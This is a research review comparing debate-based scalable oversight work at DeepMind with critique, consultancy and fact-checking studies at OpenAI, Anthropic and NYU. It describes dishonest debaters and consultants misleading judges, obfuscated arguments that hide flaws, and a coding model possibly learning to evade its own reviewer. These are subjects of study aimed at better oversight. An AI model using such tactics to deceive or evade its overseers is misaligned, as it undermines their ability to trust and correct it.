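# Google DeepMind's debate research compared with scalable oversight work at OpenAI, Anthropic and NYU

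## The oversight problem, the programs and the theory of debate

Scalable oversight is AI safety research into ways to supervise AI systems accurately even when they know more, or can do more, than their supervisors. Google DeepMind calls its work on this "amplified oversight". The problem arises from the usual way of training language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's outputs, developers train a second model to predict which outputs people prefer, and the main model learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. This works while the raters can recognise a good answer. Once they cannot tell a right answer from a convincing one, the same procedure trains the model to be convincing, and developers cannot detect the failure from the ratings alone.

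*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, but can only judge others, such as a backflip by an oddly built robot. For still harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to find without help. Long answers are also hard to supervise. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and no developer could pay experts to read a whole contract for every training label.

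Most experiments use a much smaller version of the problem. Suppose a person must say whether the narrator of a long story knew about a theft, but has not read the story. In a debate, two models that have read it take opposite sides and quote passages to persuade the person, who acts as judge. (A weaker model can also play the judge.) In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert, who argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one the other half. In direct question answering, the judge gets no help from a stronger model. Hiding the story from the judge creates an information asymmetry, which stands in for a real gap in ability. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 because models were then weaker than people at most tasks. A careful reader or an answer key can settle what the narrator knew, so the exercise is a case of sandwiching, in which the model is better than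 its supervisors at the task but someone else can check how well they did.

Researchers have two broad strategies for coping with a weak supervisor. One is to improve the supervisor's judgment, which is the purpose of debate and of critique models, trained to point out errors in another model's output. Debate fails if a debater persuades the judge of a falsehood. The other strategy, weak-to-strong generalization, leaves the supervision poor and trains a strong model on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that the strong model will outperform the weaker one because it already has the relevant knowledge and the labels only need to bring it out. This fails if the strong model learns to reproduce its supervisor's mistakes.

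### Who worked on what

Debate started at OpenAI, where three researchers wrote the 2018 paper. It became a DeepMind topic largely because Geoffrey Irving moved there. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls leading OpenAI's Reflection Team and later DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team. In a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, he discussed three projects meant to bring debate closer: using language models to find flaws in language models, getting them to support claims with citations, and estimating how uncertain they should be about the quality of an answer. According to his *Reflections on AISI*, he decided in December 2023 to leave for the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and started in April 2024. He has since left to co-found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research with a strong emphasis on theory.

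Jan Leike spent four years at DeepMind before moving to OpenAI in early 2021, he said in the AXRP episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He co-led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 with a promise of 20% of its computing power over four years. He also co-wrote OpenAI's papers on weak-to-strong generalization and on critique models. In May 2024 he resigned, saying publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days. Leike joined Anthropic about two weeks later. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also worked on weak-to-strong generalization, is now at Anthropic too, according to his Foresight Institute profile. Both men co-wrote *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which continues that work on Anthropic's alignment blog.

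The university experiments also involved more than one institution. Julian Michael and colleagues ran their 2023 debate study at New York University, with ties to Anthropic. Akbir Khan led a 2024 study from University College London with Anthropic co-authors. Comparing laboratories therefore partly means comparing the same researchers at different dates, and agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than it would be if they had developed independently. DeepMind's most distinctive contribution is its theoretical work on debate.

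### The debate game

In the game that Irving and colleagues described, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The debate provides a training signal, so after training a user can ask for the answer without a debate.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only this line of argument, and nothing about beaches, February weather or Hawaii. If both debaters are strong, the line they chose is evidence about all the lines they passed over, much as a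 single game between two Go professionals lets an amateur guess which of them is better.

The theory of debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The authors hope that, if this claim holds, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone). They treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings but not in others.

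The formal support for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In the theory, the judge is a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, the judge computes H(q) and can settle problems in the class P. If a model proposes an answer x for the judge to check, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), the class NP. If an opponent then replies with y, this extends to questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further turn adds a quantifier, and a debate of polynomial length lets the judge settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

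Counting primes shows how this can work. Alice states how many primes there are below some n-bit number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the two halves is also false, and Bob identifies such a half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about n rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who until then has only had to add and subtract, tests whether it is prime.

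To name the false half, Bob must know the true counts. The theorem assumes that he has unlimited computation to find them and that the judge never errs on the final step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy for these reasons.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports an experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw only a few pixels. The two debaters saw the whole image, and each claimed a digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% in debate; with four, it rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. These debates required the dishonest debater to commit to one false digit at the start. Without that rule, accuracy was 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters were search algorithms with direct access to the judge, and neither could misstate a pixel. The experiment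 therefore tested whether an honest debater can beat selective evidence, which is easier than beating false statements in ordinary language.

### Obfuscated arguments

The first serious tests with people revealed a problem that the theorem had assumed would not arise. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates about physics questions between human debaters before human judges. Beth Barnes, who told AXRP (2021) that she was a researcher at OpenAI at the time, and her group fixed several weaknesses as they appeared. When debaters exploited ambiguous wording, for instance, the group introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since it was saved, so a change in the opponent's story shows up as a contradiction.

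They could not find a fix for one tactic, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument that both sides know is wrong somewhere, though neither can say where. The debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way, and so on. Before long, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to prove almost anything. A judge who inspects a single step will nearly always find it sound. Long honest arguments look much the same, and for some of those in the researchers' own debates, the judge would have needed to be at least 99% confident about individual steps to favour the honest side.

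Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is a 2,048-bit number that is the product of large primes. An honest debater can show with a quick test that it has factors. The dishonest one claims that it has no prime factor below some X and none above X. One of these claims is false, but to reliably tell which one at every level of the argument, an opponent would have to be able to factor the number. They do not expect this trick to be a problem in real debates, since a judge could learn to distrust it. The physics arguments worried them more because they had no similar sign that a judge could learn to recognize.

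If the honest debater has only polynomial time, the class of problems that debate can be trusted with shrinks greatly, from PSPACE to MA, which roughly contains problems whose answers have a written proof short enough for an efficient checker to verify using random sampling. Experts are often justified in being 90% confident of something without being able to write out, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step, and debate was supposed to reach such knowledge.

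### Doubly-efficient debate

In their 2023 theory, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at DeepMind accept the smaller class and study how little human judgment debate needs. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. A task is a computation in which some steps consult the oracle. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation, and the judge needs very few human answers.

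Complexity theory has results in which a weak verifier checks a single powerful prover, but the main ones fail when the computation queries a black box, or oracle. Adding a second prover with opposed interests restores the verifier's power, which is why competition matters in debate. A second prover may not be the only remedy, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for computations that use an oracle.

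In the simplest protocol with cross-examination, the first debater writes out the whole computation, the second claims that one step is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For a task of T steps, the debaters' work grows only slightly faster than T, and the number of human judgments stays constant.

People disagree with each other and with themselves, so a second version treats the oracle's answers as random. Suppose a researcher wants a meta-analysis of whether caffeine helps students learn, excluding studies with clear methodological flaws. The first debater drops a study and estimates that three quarters of people would call it flawed. The second debater can accept that estimate or stop the debate there. If it stops the debate, human raters judge only that study, and the first debater wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

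This version also requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of each oracle answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add this requirement because small errors in the estimates could add up over many steps. The number of human judgments then grows with K². The saving is very large if K is a small constant, but it disappears once K reaches about the square root of T, and for an arbitrary computation K can be as large as T.

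The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately, and the oracle must not be systematically wrong. The biggest drawback is the need for a complete record. A coding model trained this way would have to justify every piece of its code in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. That removes the room for obfuscation, but it also removes the original appeal of debate, which was that debaters could focus on the one disputed point and leave the rest unwritten.

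### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to restore the zooming by changing the second debater's task. Bob, now called the estimator, no longer has to find the flaw in an argument and only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice, the prover, has to show that his estimates are wrong.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. Alice earns a small payment if her answer matches a yes or no drawn at random with Bob's probability.
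2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a joint probability distribution over the ways in which the subclaims could be true or false.
4. The protocol draws one set of truth values from that distribution and computes the answer they imply for the original claim. Alice is paid according to how far this differs from Bob's earlier probability, provided the difference is in the direction she named. If it is in the other direction, she loses that amount. Bob's payoff is the reverse of hers.
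5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the question. In the last round human judgment takes the place of Bob's estimates.

In an obfuscated argument, Alice might offer ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, without either player knowing which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being the false one. His estimates are consistent because his joint distribution still implies that the whole argument fails. Alice must then pick a subclaim on which Bob is badly wrong, but she cannot identify one because her obfuscation hides the flaw from her too. She will most likely pick a true subclaim, where Bob's estimate is off by 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again one level down, his estimate is off by 1 percentage point.

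An honest Alice can still beat a dishonest Bob. If he underrates a true claim, he must either keep underrating its parts until human judgment contradicts him, or drift back towards the truth and contradict his earlier estimate. Alice gains in both cases, and because the stakes rise each round, her last gain outweighs her earlier losses. Bob can escape this only by spreading a large error so thinly over many subclaims that no single estimate looks bad. The theorem rules this out by requiring the argument to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A chain of q steps that must all hold has ρ = q, the worst case.

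With d levels of subclaims, an honest prover who has a stable decomposition and can answer every subclaim in it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. For any given prover, some estimator can limit the average payoff to about that figure times the share of questions the prover answers correctly. So a prover who often lies earns measurably less than an honest one could. The second guarantee holds without stability, so the protocol may reject a true argument that lacks stability, but it does not reward a false one. For mathematics, where one bad step ruins a proof, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving the subclaims to a proof checker.

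An earlier version of the main theorem, which defined stability using conditional probabilities, was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it with the definition above, which appears in the July 2026 revision.

### From theorems to training

The corrected theorem is still some way from a training method. The bound on the size of Bob's strategy contains the factor 2^(3q), about a billion for ten subclaims, so q has to stay very small. But the protocol improves most on naive recursive debate when ρ is much smaller than q, and there is little room for that when q is three or four. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, and leaves open whether ordinary training would find one. It constructs the estimator by a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Resolution makes the point about debate in general that a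 safe equilibrium is no use if practical training cannot reach it. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had already suggested one way training might fail to reach it, a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies, and so make lying profitable again.

None of the theorems establishes that people can reliably judge the last step of a debate, and a judge who already believes a falsehood may not give it up. It is also unknown how many practical questions have stable decompositions that a model could find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect stability where a conclusion rests on many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science or law, but they argue for this from examples.

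In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) list prover-estimator debate as the theoretical contribution of DeepMind's amplified oversight team. They report that most of the team's effort, especially recently, goes into empirical work on various forms of debate. The team had not published this empirical work as of July 2026.

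## Experiments with people as supervisors

Experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge the arguments in a debate. Most experiments with human supervisors date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are now far behind the best, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Their results on which kinds of help people can use remain more relevant, and studies from 2025 and 2026 address some of these findings.

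### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested sandwiching, until then only a proposal, at Anthropic with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU has exam questions, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the whole story. Participants could question a 52-billion-parameter chat model however they liked and restart the conversation when they doubted an answer. For QuALITY, the model had the story in its prompt. Each person answered 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

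| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Vote of four people, no model | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the experiments by Bowman and colleagues, a single person assisted by the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone on both MMLU and QuALITY. Assistance raised a single person's score by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. The largest gain they report, 36 points, is the difference between group votes with and without assistance on QuALITY.

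Five people took part in each task, but Bowman and colleagues excluded the top scorer on each from the results. On MMLU, the excluded person scored 84% without the model, while the other four averaged 57%. On QuALITY, the corresponding scores were 89% and 49%. Bowman and colleagues explain that both did better alone than the model did, so they could not serve as weaker supervisors. The researchers concede that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model fails to help. Including the two would have raised the unaided averages by about five points on MMLU and eight on QuALITY.

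The experiment also relaxed the original sandwiching design, in which non-experts may retrain the model until they trust it and experts then check the result. Here the participants could only talk to a fixed model, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a supervisor could not do if the answer were unknown.

The participants' notes describe the tactics that worked. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation and looked it up in the story. On MMLU, they asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, or asked whether each option was true or false in a fresh conversation. Participants still trusted the model too much at times. When the MMLU vote reached its maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, so the experiment tested whether people can filter out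 the errors of a cooperative assistant.

### Debates between people

Debate forces one side to mislead, and the first tests of it on QuALITY found no benefit. At New York University, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers to argue briefly for a right or wrong answer, with quotations from the story. The 194 crowdworkers who judged had 90 seconds with the story and were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. A follow-up by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes per judgment. With only a mild incentive to abstain when unsure, these judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and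 counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result using the same collection of stories. Judges saw only the passages that debaters chose to quote. The judges could question the debaters and continue for as many rounds as they wanted, so a debater always had to expect another reply. The 19 participants included 12 members of the university's debate team. In consultancy, the lone expert could write twice as much per turn as each debater, which kept the amount of text equal.

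The scoring rule rewarded judges for reporting their true confidence. A judge who gave probability p to the correct answer after choosing to continue t times scored log₂(p) − 0.05t. Answering "50%" at once scored −1. Before the penalty for extra rounds, giving 90% to the right answer scored about −0.15, and giving 90% to the wrong one scored about −3.3. Continuing was worthwhile only if the judge expected another round to raise log₂(p) by more than 0.05. Each debater scored log₂ of the probability the judge gave to their side.

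Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges' scores were worse than their accuracy suggests, averaging −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. In consultancies, they would have scored better by answering "50%" immediately. Overconfidence was part of the reason, as debate judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

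Michael and colleagues then looked for the cause of each wrong verdict. In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, before anyone could reply to the new reasoning. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They expect better debaters and more patient judges to reduce the errors in debate, and better liars to make consultancy worse. However, better debaters would include better dishonest ones, and these percentages are based on only about 25 mistakes in each condition.

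When GPT-4 replaced the experts, judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy, which was not a significant difference. Michael and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 being weak as both a debater and a consultant. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters did. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. They add that GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest, or their own prompts, may have limited its performance.

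"Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts" infers that more skilled arguers make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. This is plausible, but the study compared only two levels of skill, GPT-4 and humans, and neither GPT-4 result differed significantly from either human result. Khan et al.'s 2024 study, which also used human judges, found that verdicts tended to be more accurate when debaters were more persuasive.

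Two features of the study limit what can be concluded from the 10-point gap. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June, so the participants and their experience differed between conditions, though partial controls supported the result. Also, unlike in the experiments of Parrish and colleagues, judges could not skim the story but could ask questions and prolong the debate, and the data cannot show which of these changes mattered.

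### Critics for code

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to describe flaws in summaries, giving human supervisors a critic instead of a pair of debaters. According to *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws much more often when they saw these critiques, and larger models improved more at writing critiques than at writing summaries.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code that ChatGPT had written. They built a critic from the GPT-4 family, called CriticGPT.

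1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts.
2. The same contractors ranked several critiques of the altered code. They knew of at least one real bug, so they could tell which critiques had caught it.
3. OpenAI used these rankings to train the critic by reinforcement learning from human feedback, with a reward model that predicts them.
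4. When the critic is in use, a search procedure makes it quote parts of the code and comment on them. The procedure produces 28 candidate critiques and picks the one with the best total of reward-model score and a bonus for each quoted part.

A larger bonus leads to longer critiques, which find more of the real bugs but also report more bugs that do not exist. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

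CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, and raters preferred its critiques to the reviewers' more than 80% of the time. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because the reviewers made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

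The evidence on naturally occurring errors is harder to interpret because two sources describe the same figure differently. McAleese and colleagues report in their abstract that raters preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) gives 63% as the preference for CriticGPT over ordinary ChatGPT. If the second description is right, the figure does not show that the critic beat people on real errors.

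People who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer invented bugs.

OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, reviewers who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critiques marked down 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison cannot show whether the critic picked out worse answers or persuaded some reviewers to agree with it.

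That ambiguity arises because CriticGPT has no opponent, so the reviewer has to notice an invented bug without help. In a debate, the opponent would gain by exposing it. Michael and colleagues describe debate as close to letting models criticise critiques, then criticise those criticisms, and so on. McAleese and colleagues accept that one round of critique may be substantially weaker than such an exchange.

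OpenAI has since put a successor to CriticGPT into daily use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that can search a whole code repository and run programs, whereas CriticGPT was given short snippets. The team accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many. A comment is worth making if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm from a false alarm.

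Developers change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This shows that they find the reviewer useful, but a developer can also defer to a wrong comment, and the figure doesn't count bugs the reviewer missed. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that it is learning to evade its own review, though they have no clean way to measure this. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or refuses certain actions by a coding agent, so that the user no longer has to.

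### Evidence for fact-checkers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at DeepMind looked for cases where a person can still help an AI that is better overall. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Their AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the size of the majority as its confidence.

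The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual people on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a vote among people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

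The researchers then tried nine forms of AI assistance on the low-confidence sentences. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations improved accuracy significantly, from 69.3% without help to 73.3%. This worked because it raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's own verdict was correct, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Also showing the AI's confidence did not fix this overtrust.

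One of the nine forms presented two AI-written cases side by side, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", as in a single-turn debate. People did not overtrust it, but they did no better than without help and may have ignored it. This matches the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which quotations also helped and one-round arguments did not. The two groups used different tasks and participants, which makes the agreement somewhat more convincing, but it does not extend to longer exchanges like those Michael and colleagues tested.

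With enough raters to take a vote, combined accuracy was 91.3% when raters saw the quotations, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters. Some of the improvement may be due to practice, because the unassisted ratings came from an earlier round. In a still later round, unassisted individuals were 82.7% accurate over the whole set, and combined accuracy was 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

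The benefit was also smaller on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that simply combining human and AI judgments added 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. People were right and the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so even a perfect method of choosing between their verdicts could add at most 8.9 points.

### Resisting a wrong adviser

A supervisor who gets help from a model must notice when the help is bad. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people do. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser that was instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first two experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, and it was right in all, half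 or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that had always been right persuaded them 95% of the time in the fifth conversation, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 61% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Participants had felt least sure about these questions. In the third experiment, the fifth question was one they had answered correctly and with high confidence, so the adviser always argued for a false answer. With feedback, it persuaded them 67% of the time if its earlier advice had been good and 21% if it had been bad. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which was not a significant difference.

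People did not reliably find true arguments more convincing than false ones, and true arguments had no advantage on the questions participants were least sure about. In the fourth experiment, where participants were confident in their first answers, human advisers won 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78% and 63% of the time, a gap that just missed statistical significance. Some knowledge of the subject seems to help people resist false arguments, but debate is meant for judges who have little.

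These advisers faced no opponent, so the results are evidence against consultancy but do not test debate. They also suggest that GPT-4's poor lying in the study by Michael and colleagues was a temporary limitation, although judges in that study could ask for quotations from a story, whereas these participants had no text to check.

In earlier studies, Bowman and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Parrish and colleagues (in their single-turn experiment) all told participants the right answer after each question. People supervising a more capable AI would often not get this feedback, and might do worse than the participants in these studies.

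### Limits of the designs

Experiments like these can show that one kind of help works better than another for similar people on similar questions. Their accuracy figures cannot be compared directly across studies, because some judges could skim the story, some saw only quotations and others could search the web. Hiding a story creates a gap in knowledge that half an hour of reading would close, so the story experiments do not test judges who could read everything and still not follow the reasoning. The work on code and fact-checking is closer to real use, but people inserted or found the bugs and supplied the reference verdicts, so the results exclude errors that no person can recognise.

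None of these studies measured whether better supervision produces a better model. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal test would train one coding model with critic-assisted ratings and another without, but that this was too expensive. Michael and colleagues point out that there may be a dishonest strategy that would defeat their judges but that their debaters didn't find. Searching for one would require training debaters on a very large number of judged debates, and their 413 debates and consultancies took about seven months to collect.

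## Experiments with models as judges

Using a weaker model as the judge removes most of this cost. Researchers can run thousands of debates and change the judge, the debaters or the task while keeping everything else fixed. The two main studies of this kind, both from 2024, prompted existing models to debate and did not train them on the judge's verdicts. They therefore test whether a judge can use a debate to find the right answer, but not how models would behave after being trained to win.

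### Hidden stories and verified quotations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) hid the QuALITY stories from the judge, as Michael and colleagues had done, but used models as the experts. Debates ran for three rounds. A program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified, and the researchers told the judge to trust only those. In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo was both expert and model judge, so the judge was weaker only because it could not read the story.

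| Condition | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | 89% or more (estimate) |

Compared with judging without help, debate gave model judges about 60% of the accuracy gain that reading the story did. This ratio is called the performance gap recovered (PGR).

The human results come from 21 people who made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Unlike the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues, they did not learn the right answers during the test, which makes their 10-point advantage in debate more relevant to real supervision. The 60% accuracy of people without help is less comparable, because it comes from a separate experiment on 24 other questions. Letting people question the debaters did not change their accuracy. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater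 had chosen poor quotations, and in 74% of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

Much of the benefit seems to come from the quotations. The model judge did better with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, and worse with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues had already found that human judges also did better with quotations alone. Khan and colleagues accept that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

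### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Khan and colleagues also asked whether debate works better as debaters become more persuasive. They measured a debater's win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks its answer, after having it argue both sides of each question. They then summarised the win rates as Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

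1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Neither measure needs an answer key. To make a model more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N versions of an argument and a second model picks the one it finds most convincing. Like the judge, the second model has not read the story. With 16 versions, GPT-4-Turbo was rated 141 and GPT-3.5 was rated −60, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates between the two.

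In a tournament of 20 debaters, models were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same model debated each other, judges were more accurate if the model was more persuasive. This trend held for three model judges, though it was weaker when the model that selected the arguments differed from the judge. Human judges were also less accurate with two less persuasive debaters.

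More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This is partly because a consultant defends the right answer only half the time, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer is right half the time. Julian Michael said in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the model judge in this study accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Such a judge can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it rejects only wrong answers. The 54% in the table is therefore due in large part to how readily the judge accepted the consultant's answers. Human judges were harder to fool, and for them the gap between debate and consultancy was 10 points instead of 22.

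### DeepMind's nine tasks

A judge who cannot read the story has a strong reason to listen to the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate still helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. Three of their nine tasks involved a text that the judge could not see. Five had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, exam questions, graduate-level science and common misconceptions. The ninth used questions with images. The DeepMind team sampled 128 questions per task and made about five million model calls. Gemini Pro 1.5 served as the debater, and four models served as judges.

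Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on all the tasks, although Kenton and colleagues call the difference on the image task significant in their main text and not in an appendix. The comparison with direct question answering was much less favourable:

| Judge | Debate, text hidden | Debate, nothing hidden | Debate, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse | not tested |
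| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference (p = 0.1) | not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same as debaters) | better | worse | no significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it could read the text. On the other tasks, Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. That is reasonable, but only one of those two judges showed a positive result, and it was modest. Khan and colleagues had already seen something similar in preliminary work. GPT-4 judging its own debates did better than ordinary prompting on only one of ten standard benchmarks, and Claude 2 gained nothing from GPT-4's debates.

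The mistakes also differed. In Khan and colleagues' study, the usual problem was a weak honest debater. DeepMind researchers read 12 logic-puzzle debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, and in 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge had failed to use it.

### Is consultancy too easy to beat?

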